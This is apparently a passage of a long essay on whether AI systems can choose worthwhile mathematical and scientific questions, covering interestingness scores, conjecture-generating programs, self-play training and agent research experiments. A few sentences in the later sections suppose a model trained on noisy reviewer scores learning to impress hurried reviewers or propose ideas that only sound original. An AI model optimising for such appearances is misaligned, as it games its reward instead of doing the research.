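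Simple numbers show how such a score works. Suppose a library contains 40 theorems with 30-line proofs, or 1,200 lines in all. Somebody notices that every proof repeats a version of the same argument, and turns it into a lemma (a helper theorem) with a 50-line proof. The 40 proofs shrink to 10 lines each, so the new total is 50 + 40 × 10 = 450 lines, and the lemma is worth 750 lines. In general, if a lemma costs c lines and shortens n proofs from a lines to b, then

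value = n(a − b) − c.

Here the lemma pays for itself with the third proof that uses it.

The score misses a lot. It would be the same if all 40 theorems were pointless. Adding 360 trivial variations of them, with proofs of the same length, would raise the lemma's value to 7,950 lines without teaching anyone anything. A counterexample that shortens no other proof has a negative score, however famous the conjecture it refutes. So does a definition whose uses haven't been found yet. Property (T) would have scored badly in 1967, because the proofs about expanders that it later made possible did not exist yet. The shortest proof also isn't always the one that explains the most.

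Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026), in *Compression is all you need*, looked for compression in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. They calculated how long each definition and theorem would be if every term were replaced by its definition, and every earlier theorem by its proof, until only basic symbols remained. The longest would be about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. This expanded length roughly doubles with every layer of definitions, while the text people write stays at around 50 to 120 tokens (words or symbols) per entry.

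Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is the small part of provable mathematics where definitions save a huge amount of writing. The rest includes endless theorems such as "no assignment of true and false satisfies this list of conditions", for a long and arbitrary list. For most of them, no known method does fundamentally better than trying the possibilities. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) recommends that AI agents look for the compressible regions, on the grounds that results there are the most likely to be fruitful and explainable.

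Aksenov and colleagues propose two scores for an entry in the library, which they name "taste" and "interest":

T₀ = (expanded length of statement and proof) / (written length of statement and proof)

I₀ = (written length of proof) / (written length of statement)

I₀ is high for a theorem like Fermat's, which is easy to state and very hard to prove. But it is also easy to construct statements that have a high I₀ and that few people would care about. One example is "these axioms give no proof of 0 = 1 in fewer than k symbols", where k is a gigantic number with a short description. The statement is short, and logicians have shown that its proof must be enormous. Changing k produces as many of these statements as you like. I₀ can also be low for an important theorem. Gangloff's example is Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, which can be proved in a few lines.

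To correct for this, Aksenov and colleagues borrow from PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. Picture a reader who wanders through the library. With probability α, the reader follows a reference from the current entry to an earlier one that it uses. Otherwise the reader jumps to a random entry, favoring those with a high J₀, which is a weighted average of T₀ and I₀. The score of an entry v is the share of time the reader spends there:

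I₁(v) = α Σ I₁(u) · w(u,v)/W(u) + (1 − α) · J₀(v)/Z

The sum runs over all entries u. Here w(u,v) is the number of times u refers to v, W(u) is the total number of references in u, and Z is the sum of all the J₀ scores. A minor lemma can now score well because important theorems rely on it. Adding hundreds of trivial variations helps less than before if their scores are low. However, the formula can only rank what is already in the library, whereas an explorer would have to propose new definitions as it goes. Aksenov and colleagues leave open whether it could do that efficiently.

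Searching for valuable statements may also produce many worthless ones. *Flood and Harvest* (2026) uses the same compression model to construct cases in which a generator cannot cover the valuable statements without also producing trivia, though it can in a more orderly case.

### Comparing the scores with mathematicians' choices

Gangloff tested whether measures like these agree with mathematicians. The people who write Mathlib list each file's main results in its documentation, 3,205 theorems in all. Volunteers also keep lists of important theorems, and some theorems have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. For each measure, Gangloff calculated how often a theorem that people had singled out ranks higher than another theorem from the same subfield. Random guessing would rank it higher 50% of the time.

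| Measure | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof length / statement length | 68.5% | 66.6% | 69.3% |
| Depth of the chain of earlier results | 72.5% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| All features available once there is a proof | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| Language model that sees only the statement | 75.9% | 81.4% | 76.7% |
| How much later proofs use the theorem | 58.1% | 63.0% | 63.4% |

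The ratio of proof length to statement length, which is close to I₀, is informative, but no single feature does as well as the combination. Mathematicians tend to favor new theorems whose proofs are long relative to their statements and rest on many layers of earlier results from several subfields. Later use is the weakest measure in the table, and adding it to the other features brings no improvement. This counts against equating how interesting a theorem is with how much it helps prove others.

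For definitions, by contrast, later use predicts which ones the authors list as main definitions 67.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the features available at the outset and 54.9% for the language model. As Gangloff puts it, theorems are valued for what they contain and definitions for what they enable. This fits the history of property (T).

These results are about finished theorems, and questions come before proofs. In a separate test on 20,144 research papers, Gangloff tried to predict which results authors would mention in their introductions. Predictions based on features of the statement alone were right only 52.9% of the time, and a language model's were right 66.9% of the time. Mathlib also contains only results that somebody thought worth including. To make the comparison harder, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of well-known theorems, such as special cases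 and weaker versions, and tested whether the features could be used to identify the original. Without clues from the surrounding text, this worked 33% of the time, compared with 21% for guessing. This small advantage mostly disappeared on types of variant absent from the training data. Researchers routinely have to choose between similar versions of a question, and these measures are poor at distinguishing them.

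### Is there anything for a machine to learn from?

AI became good at formal proofs partly because proving a theorem in Lean is a *verifiable task*, one whose success anybody can check quickly and cheaply. A model can try thousands of problems, and its developers can reinforce whatever worked. Question-asking seems to lack this advantage, which suggests an argument that machines cannot learn it:

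1. To train a machine to do something well, you need a signal that shows when it has succeeded.
2. The worth of a question becomes clear only after years.
3. That worth also depends on what people happen to care about.
4. So there is no usable signal, and nobody can train a machine to ask good questions.

Language models can acquire some taste in questions without a signal, because they start out by imitating text. Imitation requires examples but no scores, and the text includes centuries of questions that people thought worth asking. The language model in Gangloff's table was not trained on the choices it was predicting. It did slightly better on papers that appeared after its release, so it wasn't simply remembering which results became famous. But imitation offers no obvious way to develop better taste than the people being imitated. Programs that play Go surpassed people by playing against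 themselves, but they had a signal to learn from because the rules of Go settle who has won.

The delay matters less than it seems to, because developers can use old questions to show a model what people knew at some date and train it to predict what they later valued. Gangloff tried this with the lists of important theorems in Mathlib. Among theorems not yet on a list, those that people added within the next two and a half years typically ranked higher than 87% to 89% of the rest. This was an easy test, because most of them were textbook theorems already known to be important. In predicting which results later papers would cite, the features and the language model together were right only 60.1% of the time.

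AI could also shorten the delay between a good definition and its payoff, since people spend much of that time proving things. An AI that proves theorems in hours could adopt a new definition on trial, develop its consequences and count the lines it saves, as in the example of the 40 theorems. Gangloff similarly suggests keeping new definitions provisionally and judging them by their use. This would work best when the payoff is close to the subject the definition came from. To discover the value of property (T), a system would have had to try it on networks as well as on groups. Outside mathematics, experiments also take time.

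People's interests are easier to learn than you might expect. In Mathlib, a single set of feature weights for all groups preserved 91% to 99% of what Gangloff could predict about each group's choices. Algebraists and probabilists, for example, did not seem to want measurably different things. Individual authors' tastes differed, but the differences were small and stable.

However, interests change, and the most important questions are often the ones that change them. Hadari and Koberda describe the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of mathematics, in which the questions mathematicians consider important are one of five parts of the subject, along with its language, accepted statements, forms of reasoning and standards. Progress can change all five. The Langlands letter changed what number theorists wanted to know, so a model trained on their choices up to 1966 might well have ranked the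 letter's questions low. A better test of whether a model can recognize such questions would be to train it only on mathematics from before 1967 and see how highly it ranks the letter's questions. Predicting additions to a list two years ahead does not test this ability.

The argument also applies to people. A doctoral student has to choose a topic without knowing what anyone will think of it in thirty years, and learns how to do so through advisers, reading, and small successes. Mathematicians have also relied on a substitute signal. Bessis points out that solving a famous conjecture used to show that you had invented good concepts, because it was hard to do without them. AI can now solve conjectures without producing concepts that people can use, so a solution is becoming a less reliable sign of good concepts, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

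So the argument doesn't show that machines can't learn to ask questions, but it does identify what will be hardest to teach them, which is judging definitions that no one has used yet and questions that change what people want to know. Even if the worth of a question depends entirely on human interests, it follows only that people have to judge questions, not that they have to ask them. The Birch Test, which He describes, separates these roles. A discovery passes if no person chose the data, literature or algorithm behind it, experts can understand it, and it matters to the scientific community. As of November 2025, He thought that a few discoveries had come close but none had passed.

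## Machines that pose mathematical questions

Computer programs have posed mathematical questions since the 1970s, and mathematicians have written dozens of papers answering them. The programs differ in how they filter out dull questions and how much of the filtering they leave to people.

### Before language models

Douglas Lenat's 1977 program AM started with simple ideas about sets and worked through a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or defining a variant of it. According to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025), AM relied on 243 hand-picked rules of thumb. One was to look at extreme cases. When AM applied this rule to the number of divisors a number has, it arrived at the numbers with exactly two, the primes. AM's famous finds were rediscoveries, though, and Lenat knew elementary number theory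 when he wrote the rules, so it is hard to tell how much of that theory the rules contained from the start.

Simon Colton's program HR, from 2000, built new concepts from old ones using a small set of general operations. For example, it could start with the relation y = x × z. Requiring only that some z exists gives "x divides y". Counting the numbers x that divide y gives the number of divisors of y, and setting that count to 2 gives the primes. HR scored each concept on measures such as how few steps it took to build and how often later concepts used it. It found conjectures by comparing the examples of different concepts. One of its inventions was the refactorable number, which is divisible by the number of its divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by 6. It turned out that two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990.

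Graffiti had far more success with mathematicians. Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote it at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s to make conjectures about graphs, which are networks of dots and lines. Many numbers describe a graph. The independence number, for example, is the size of the largest set of dots with no lines between them, and the average distance is the average number of lines on the shortest route between two dots. In a ring of six dots, these are 3 and 1.8. Graffiti had a table of such numbers for up to about 200 graphs. It generated inequalities of a few simple forms, such as I ≤ J or I + J ≤ K + L, and kept those that held for every graph in the table. One of these conjectures, now a theorem, was that the average distance is never more than the independence number.

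Most inequalities of this kind are worthless, so more than half of the program consisted of filters. DeLaVina describes several in *Some History of the Development of Graffiti*. One deleted any inequality that followed from two others. Another discarded a statement about a special class of graphs if it also held for graphs in general, and a third favored inequalities between quantities with little in common. Fajtlowicz also looked through the output, added counterexamples to the table and ran the program again.

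DeLaVina, a former student of Fajtlowicz's, reran the 1980s version of Graffiti with 19 quantities and 164 graphs. It found 52 inequalities, and a filter kept 23. DeLaVina thought six of these were interesting, but only one was still open. With sums of quantities added, 4,214 inequalities held, and the filters removed 97% of them, leaving 115. DeLaVina set aside those that were known or trivial and sent the remaining 92 to Fajtlowicz, who marked five within half an hour. People therefore still rejected most of what the filters kept. Fajtlowicz once said he didn't announce more of Graffiti's conjectures partly because "I can't estimate their value".

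Even so, Graffiti's conjectures had inspired about eighty papers by the time DeLaVina wrote this history, some by Erdős and other leading mathematicians. A simple program can therefore generate questions that experts want to answer, at least if people choose what it measures and pick from its output. Graffiti could not invent a new quantity, however.

The Ramanujan Machine, from 2021, looked for formulas for constants such as π and e. It calculated the values of a huge number of endless fractions with simple patterns to a few digits, and compared them with the values of expressions that contain the constant. Any match then had to survive a check to many more digits. One formula it found was

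e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))).

If you stop at the 8, you already get 2.7183. Agreement to fifty digits is almost certainly not a coincidence, but it doesn't show why the formula is true. Mathematicians soon proved several of these formulas. He counts the Ramanujan Machine among the notable successes of AI in mathematics, along with work Google DeepMind published the same year.

DeepMind's researchers worked with mathematicians who study knots. Some numbers that describe a knot come from algebra and others from geometry, and nobody knew how certain ones were related. The team trained a neural network to predict an algebraic number from the geometric ones. It did much better than chance, so there had to be a connection, and the team found that the predictions depended mostly on three of the inputs. The mathematicians guessed a formula, found that it failed for some knots, and proved a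 corrected version. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Moradifam, 2026) says that the AI supplied the correlation and people turned it into a theorem. The same method led to a new conjecture in representation theory, which studies symmetry. In both cases, people had already settled much of the question by deciding which data to compare.

### Training a model to ask

A conjecture-making program can also be used in training. In self-play, one model proposes statements, another tries to prove them, and both learn from the results. Developers typically reward the proposer for statements that the prover can only just prove, such as those it proves in about five of 100 attempts. The prover has little left to learn from a statement it proves 95 times, and if it never succeeds, there is no proof to learn from. As the prover improves, the proposer has to produce harder statements.

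Self-play therefore provides a training signal for asking questions, but the signal measures only difficulty. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) shows this clearly. It treats all theorems as a network and links theorems x and y only if

|succ(x, f) − succ(y, f)| ≤ ε for every prover f,

where succ(x, f) is the chance that f proves x, and ε is a small number. In other words, linked theorems are about equally hard for every prover. One type of conjecturer in this framework takes random steps along the links, starting from theorems it already has. Nothing in the network records whether anyone would want to know the answer, so the conjecturer could wander forever among theorems that are hard and pointless. Tsoukalas and colleagues mention another limitation of a self-play system called Minimo, which is that it never goes beyond the definitions it started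 with.

Tsoukalas and colleagues instead tried to train a system to recognize interesting concepts. Their environment, FERMAT, has nine operations like HR's for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover. A language model wrote short programs to score each new concept, and the system used the scores to choose which concepts to develop further. The researchers graded each program by counting how many of 180 concepts and theorems from an introductory number theory textbook the system rediscovered with it. The language model then wrote new programs based on the best ones so far. The table shows the average number of rediscoveries in a one-minute run.

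| How the system scored concepts | Starting with zero and "next number" | Starting with basic arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Best of HR's scores (fewest steps to build) | 8.2 | 8.6 |
| Programs by GPT-4o, without revision | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Programs improved over many rounds | 10.2 | 22.4 |
| The same, with a library of reusable parts | 9.6 | 24.0 |

The system started from zero and "next number" and got as far as multiplication, divisibility and counting divisors. When it started with arithmetic, it also found the primes, but by then it had accumulated so many other concepts that it rarely did anything useful with the primes. It also had trouble finding the textbook's conjectures. The improved programs did much better than HR's hand-written scores, even though GPT-4o-mini, which wrote the programs, was a weak language model by 2026 standards. But the test rewards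 a system only for finding what is already in a textbook, so a program that led to a valuable new concept would have received no credit for it.

### Asking language models for conjectures

A simpler method is to ask a language model for a new conjecture. *Mining Math Conjectures from LLMs* (2024) did this for a topic in group theory and used algebra software to look for counterexamples. The surviving conjectures were original but simple. *Can LLM generate interesting mathematical research problems?* (2026) describes an agent that produced 665 problems in differential geometry. Many were new to experts, who thought they had research value, but the paper calls them "not so exciting" and says none resembled the Poincaré conjecture.

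In *Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026), an agent borrowed the idea for its question from the Jacobian conjecture, then a famous open problem. Seen from above, points close together on a spiral ramp look distinct, but points far apart can appear in the same place because each floor lies directly over the one below. The conjecture says that a map made from polynomials can't send two different points to the same place in this way if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches small regions, is a constant other than zero.

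The agent, Moonshine, applied the same idea to neural networks with n inputs, n outputs and one hidden layer of N units. It conjectured that if the determinant is positive everywhere, two different inputs never give the same output. This is easy to show when N = n. Moonshine also found two proofs for N = n + 1, one with GPT-5.5-pro and one with DeepSeek-V4-pro, and left wider networks open. The following month, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample to the original conjecture, a map in three dimensions that sends three different points to the same point. Zucker's *You Should Do a Breakthrough* quotes the post in which Levent Alpöge announced it. The counterexample doesn't refute the neural network version, which concerns different functions, but the analogy with the original conjecture no longer supports it.

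The most careful test is *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (Kambhamettu, Krashen and Ungar, November 2026). The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 a mathematics paper and asked for one new conjecture that an expert would consider worth working on. Each agent had an hour and $7 of computing. For each of 30 papers, one agent worked however it liked, while another had to chart how related theorems build on one another, recording how the setting, assumptions and conclusion changed from each theorem to the next.

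One of the papers was about Wythoff Nim, in which two players take turns removing tokens from two piles. You can take any number from one pile or the same number from both, and whoever takes the last token wins. If it is your turn and the piles hold 1 and 2, 3 and 5, or 4 and 7, you lose against a perfect opponent, and a formula using the golden ratio gives the other losing positions. The paper proved that if you relabel a finite number of positions as won or lost, the losing positions far from the start still follow the old pattern, shifted by a whole number.

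Both agents tried to extend this to a family of similar games and found in simulations that whole-number shifts don't work there. The unconstrained agent returned to the original game and proposed a refinement of the known result. The agent with the chart followed citations to a 2009 paper about certain changes to the other games, where the shift was a fraction. It then conjectured that fractional shifts work for every game in the family and any finite relabeling, which would make both earlier theorems special cases.

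Three language models judged each pair of conjectures. In 90 comparisons, they preferred the conjecture from the chart 50 times and the other one 29 times, with 11 ties. A mathematician who had written 12 of the papers, and did not know which agent had produced which conjecture, preferred the chart's in 8 of 12 cases. The judges rated the chart's conjectures as more significant and ambitious, but less plausible. The advantage could still be due to chance, because the three models' verdicts on the same pair are not independent. If each paper counts only once, an advantage this large would occur about 13% of the time if the chart made no difference.

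The test shows that the way an agent searches probably affects the quality of its questions. It compared machines only with each other, never with a mathematician, so it doesn't show how good the questions are. Nobody has proved any of the conjectures. Kambhamettu and colleagues point out that the chart favors extensions of known theorems over unexpected phenomena or links between distant fields.

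Other recent systems have similar measurement problems. The stated goal of *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) is to find the next Riemann hypothesis. It scores candidates out of ten for qualities such as potential significance, then uses Lean to check whether they are well formed, new and nontrivial. Plenty of dull statements would pass these checks. *MECA* (2026) tests whether its agent can reach a published article's conclusion without seeing the article. Success on this test is better evidence of taste, because somebody thought the conclusion worth publishing, but like the textbook test, it rewards only what people have already found.

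### A machine's question with a machine's answer

In July 2026, a computer science graduate named Matty Hempstead gave ChatGPT 5.6 Pro a link to a list of conjectures called *Written on the Wall II*, told it to pick an unsolved one and find a counterexample, and then took a nap. According to Hempstead's post, which Zucker quotes, ChatGPT refuted Conjecture 91, which had been open for about 22 years. Hempstead had never heard of the conjecture and didn't care about graph theory.

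The conjectures on the list came from another program, Graffiti.pc, which is DeLaVina's successor to Graffiti, as Ferudun (2026) explains in *Three Graffiti.pc Conjectures on Largest Induced Trees*. Graffiti.pc works in a similar way to Graffiti but has data on millions of graphs, according to *Conjecture of TxGraffiti* (2021). So one program posed the question, and another chose and answered it. But DeLaVina built Graffiti.pc and maintained the list, and Hempstead chose the list and asked for a counterexample.

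Programs had resolved conjectures made by other programs before. Roucairol (2024), in *Refutation of Spectral Graph Theory Conjectures with Search Algorithms*, used search programs to refute several of the original Graffiti's conjectures, one of them with a graph of only seven dots. The July work was new in that the person left the choice of conjecture to the machine. Ivanisvili and Xie, in *Counterexample to Majority Optimality in NICD with Erasures*, did much the same with GPT-5 Pro and a list of problems that people had posed. But an instruction to find a counterexample to any conjecture on a list rewards picking the one that is easiest to refute, so success is little evidence that the model can tell which conjecture matters.

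The other conjectures on the list give a better idea of how good Graffiti.pc's questions are. Conjecture 195 gives a condition for a graph to have a route that visits every dot exactly once. The condition compares the graph's independence number with the number of dots you would have to remove to break the graph apart. The list records it as a known theorem, which Václav Chvátal and Erdős proved in 1972. Conjecture 194 is the same except that it replaces the second number with the average of a number measured around each dot.

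That replacement doesn't work. In *Lean-Certified Infinite Counterexamples to Written on the Wall II Conjecture 194*, Beeley (2026) used OpenAI's Codex to help find and check an infinite family of counterexamples, including one with 18 dots. This graph has three dead ends. A route that visits every dot once would have to start or finish at each of them, which is impossible because a route has only two ends. The dead ends barely affect the average in the conjecture, because most dots are in a dense cluster elsewhere.

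Conjecture 141, from 2005, turned out better. It concerns the largest tree (a connected graph without loops) that you can get by deleting dots from a graph. Ferudun proved it in August with help from GPT Pro and Codex, and the main step was a new inequality that is simpler and usually stronger. It says that if a connected graph has loops but no triangles, the tree has at least

D + g − 3

dots, where D is the largest number of lines that meet at a dot and g is the length of the shortest loop. For the ring of six dots, this gives 2 + 6 − 3 = 5, which is what you get by deleting one dot. The program's question led to a better statement than the one on the list, as good questions often do. All of this still took place within a theory that people had built, using quantities that people had chosen.

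### Can machines build theories?

The most common objection to the idea that AI will take over question-asking is that models don't build theories. In an August 2026 essay, Schneier argued that they are very good at searching and at recombining existing ideas, but that none had developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. Daniel Litt was impressed by some of the results, but said in a September interview that models still struggle to build theories and identify the right questions (Li and Litt 2026, *Daniel Litt*). Even Noam Brown of OpenAI said after the company's ten August results that its model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures" (quoted in Alberto 2026).

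This seems right as a description of what models had done by August. It is less clear that recombination separates models from theory-builders. Kazhdan's property (T) itself combines ideas that mathematicians already had, and the achievement lay in choosing that combination, as Poincaré said of invention in general. If models can't build theories, they fail because they choose combinations badly or don't develop them for long enough, and both are matters of degree.

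Another reason models had built so little theory is that hardly anyone had asked them to. AI companies mostly gave their models lists of existing problems, and the researchers who did ask for new questions had small budgets, such as seven dollars and an hour, while OpenAI's many agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem. The small experiments are still some evidence for the objection, because the agents had plenty of freedom to choose and produced extensions and analogies.

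Several people expect the gap to close. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wrote in Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* that anyone who believes AI is inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed", though he didn't say when. Schneier also expects it to happen "sooner rather than later". In July, Kevin Barreto, a mathematics student who used AI to solve an Erdős problem, predicted that language models would produce theory as important as the best recent work by people in about two years, and Zucker reports that Brown agrees. Brown and Schneier were describing the models of summer 2026, so they don't really disagree with Barak and Barreto.

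Runge gives a stronger version of the objection in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (October 2026). Runge accepts that AI is now better than the best mathematicians at proving things, and hypothesizes that it will fill in everything that can be reached from existing mathematics, including some new definitions. Some unexpected definitions and points of view will still have to come from people, but AI can then fill in the mathematics they make reachable.

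The evidence since August doesn't settle the matter. In November, Gangloff still wrote that models had not mastered the leap to new and meaningful premises. The conjectures from the Wythoff Nim experiment, published the same month, are consistent with that claim. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a counterexample, because mathematicians have long suspected that a proof would require new concepts. If it contains a new theory, people will still have to find that theory and work out how much came from Claude and how much from Alpöge.

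It would be better to test theory-building directly, and Runge's essay contains a useful measure. Let

p(T | B) = the chance that a given AI system proves statement T within a computing budget B,

where T is a theorem that people know but the system has never seen. Runge proposes crediting mathematicians according to how much their work raises these chances. The same measurement would work if the author of the new mathematics were a machine.

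Suppose you choose 200 such theorems from several fields, and the system proves 40 of them. You then give it a new definition with some basic facts about it, and it proves 65 with the same budget, so the definition added 25 theorems. You can compare AI models with mathematicians by running this test on definitions that each came up with in the same year. Whoever writes the definitions must not see the 200 theorems beforehand, or they could hide the answers in the definitions. The theorems should come from several fields because a definition may turn out to be useful far from the field where it was introduced, as property (T) did for networks.

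This test would miss some theories. A definition might help people understand a subject without helping a machine prove anything, and a strong system might come up with the definition on its own while working on a proof. A slower test could cover those cases by building on the last part of the Birch Test, which *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) states as being important enough "to spark new research". Journals could publish definitions without saying whether a person or a machine wrote them, and five years later someone could count how many papers had used each one. Authorship would have to stay hidden because mathematicians might otherwise adopt or ignore a definition just because a machine wrote it.

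If Barak is right, machines' definitions should catch up with mathematicians' as models improve, whereas if Runge is right, they should keep falling short even when the same models prove theorems far better than anyone. A few years of falling short would count against Barreto's forecast, which ends in the summer of 2028, but would not show that machines can never build theories.

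## Open-ended research outside mathematics

The two tests of theory-building count either the theorems a system proves within a budget or the papers that use a definition after five years. A mathematician with a strong AI prover could get the first count overnight. Most other fields have no quick count, because finding out whether an idea is good takes laboratory work, a clinical trial or years of further research. AI's record in mathematics may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do in other fields.

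### Tasks with and without a quick check

Proving a theorem in Lean is a verifiable task, and so is making a program run faster without changing its output. An *open-ended task* has no quick and easy check. If you ask an agent to find out why language models take on different personalities, you can't write a test in advance that separates good answers from bad ones, and part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer.

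The difference matters because of how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A simple version sets the strength of each adjustment to the attempt's score minus the average score. Suppose correct proofs score 1, wrong ones score 0, and five of 100 are correct. The average is then 0.05, so the program makes each correct proof more likely with a strength of 0.95 and each wrong one less likely with a strength of 0.05. Lean can score all 100 proofs without a person reading them.

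If the attempts were research papers, somebody would have to read them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) covers only two papers because experts needed days to grade them in depth. Quicker reviews are unreliable. The AI conference NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results suggest that a second round of reviewing would reject about half of the papers the first accepted. A model trained on such scores would be rewarded partly for luck and partly for whatever impresses a hurried reviewer. The missing-signal argument is therefore too strong even outside mathematics, where a signal exists but is slow, expensive and noisy.

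Models can improve very quickly at tasks that give a good feedback signal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

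### A better theory with worse predictions

Researchers in the natural sciences can check a theory's predictions against observations, but this check can favor the wrong theory for decades. In Patel's interview *Terence Tao*, Tao points out that Copernicus's theory, in which the planets circle the Sun, was much simpler than Ptolemy's Earth-centered one but also less accurate. Astronomers had been adding corrections to Ptolemy's theory for over a thousand years. Copernicus published in 1543, but the Sun-centered theory became the more accurate one only in 1609, when Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses. For those 66 years, anyone judging by accuracy alone would have preferred Ptolemy's theory.

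A wrong idea can also predict well for a long time. In the eighteenth century, Johann Bode promoted a formula for the planets' distances from the Sun. If the Earth's distance is 1, the formula is

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ,

where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth, 2 for Mars and so on outwards. It gives 2.8 for n = 3, where nobody knew of a planet, and 19.6 for the first place beyond Saturn. Astronomers then found Uranus at 19.2 and the dwarf planet Ceres at 2.77. People got very excited, Tao says, until Neptune turned up at 30.1, where the formula gives 38.8. It had been a coincidence.

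Tao concludes that nobody can grade an idea in isolation, because its value depends on what people later do with it. Models may therefore never be able to learn to judge ideas by reinforcement, even though they learn to solve more limited problems that way. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, adds that checking a correct idea can take decades or even millennia.

Kepler's own work is a more promising case for machines. Kepler first believed that the planets' orbits fitted around the five regular solids, such as the cube, nested inside one another. Tycho Brahe's observations, which were ten times more precise than any earlier ones, showed that this was off by about 10%. Kepler tested other ideas against the same data for years until some fitted. Good data had made part of an open-ended task checkable, and a machine can try ideas much faster than Kepler could. But Brahe had to decide that the planets'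 positions were worth decades of observation before anyone knew what the data would show.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Experts can give a faster signal by judging whether an idea is promising before anyone tries it. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto paid 49 language model researchers to write one proposal each, and had a system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet write proposals on the same seven topics. A language model rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide who had written it, and 79 experts reviewed them blind.

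On a ten-point scale, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the researchers' ideas 4.84. The AI's ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, at 6.34 against 6.61, though that difference could be due to chance. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the system generated on each topic were distinct.

These reviewers had to guess whether the ideas would work. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si and the same colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea, 24 from the AI and 19 from experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a four-page paper on the results, which other experts reviewed blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for the experts' ideas on all four measures: novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI's lead disappeared, and the experts' ideas scored higher on several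 measures.

These studies show that experts' first impressions of research ideas can be misleading. If a developer had used the 2024 reviews as a training signal, the model would have learned to propose ideas that sound original but disappoint when somebody tries them. The studies don't show how good AI's ideas are now, because the language model they used is long out of date.

### Agents that choose their own hypotheses

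By 2026, agents could carry out their own ideas. In April, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured success as

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor),

where the floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, a method that reached 70 would recover half of the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. Anthropic says that the agents designed every experiment, but that people chose the problem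 and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Kirgis and colleagues ran a similar test without a score to aim for. They gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for reasoning and extra money for processors. It had to choose its hypotheses, run experiments and write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers on a scale from 1 to 6. One got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

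The second question was how to tell when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data, for example because a hospital has started treating different patients. The agent tried six statistics, found that none worked well, and wrote a paper arguing that looking inside the model offers no advantage. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

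The agents abandoned their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests. Their ideas were not the main problem, since both sets of reviewers noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five, and both agents finished with more than half of their reasoning budget unused.

Feedback from AI reviewers on the agents' drafts didn't help much either. The reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the experts later found, including the leap from six statistics to a general claim, but the agents added caveats to their papers instead of rethinking the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the training signal that open-ended research lacks. Their experiment can't show whether these reviewers were reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected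 everything would have been right both times.

The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only once to fix a software bug. Before the results came in, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not fix. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance that a paper would be good enough to accept was 30%.

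The contrast with Anthropic's experiment suggests that having a score made a big difference. Anthropic's agents could see after each experiment whether they had recovered more of the gap, whereas the agents of Kirgis and colleagues had to judge for themselves whether an idea was worth another day of work. But the two experiments also used different questions, models and budgets, and two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had nearly all the same problems, but newer models have since surpassed both. People chose the questions in both experiments.

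### What it means for Claude to lead research

Tests with a few questions can't show how much research AI does in practice. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its work. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had automated it.

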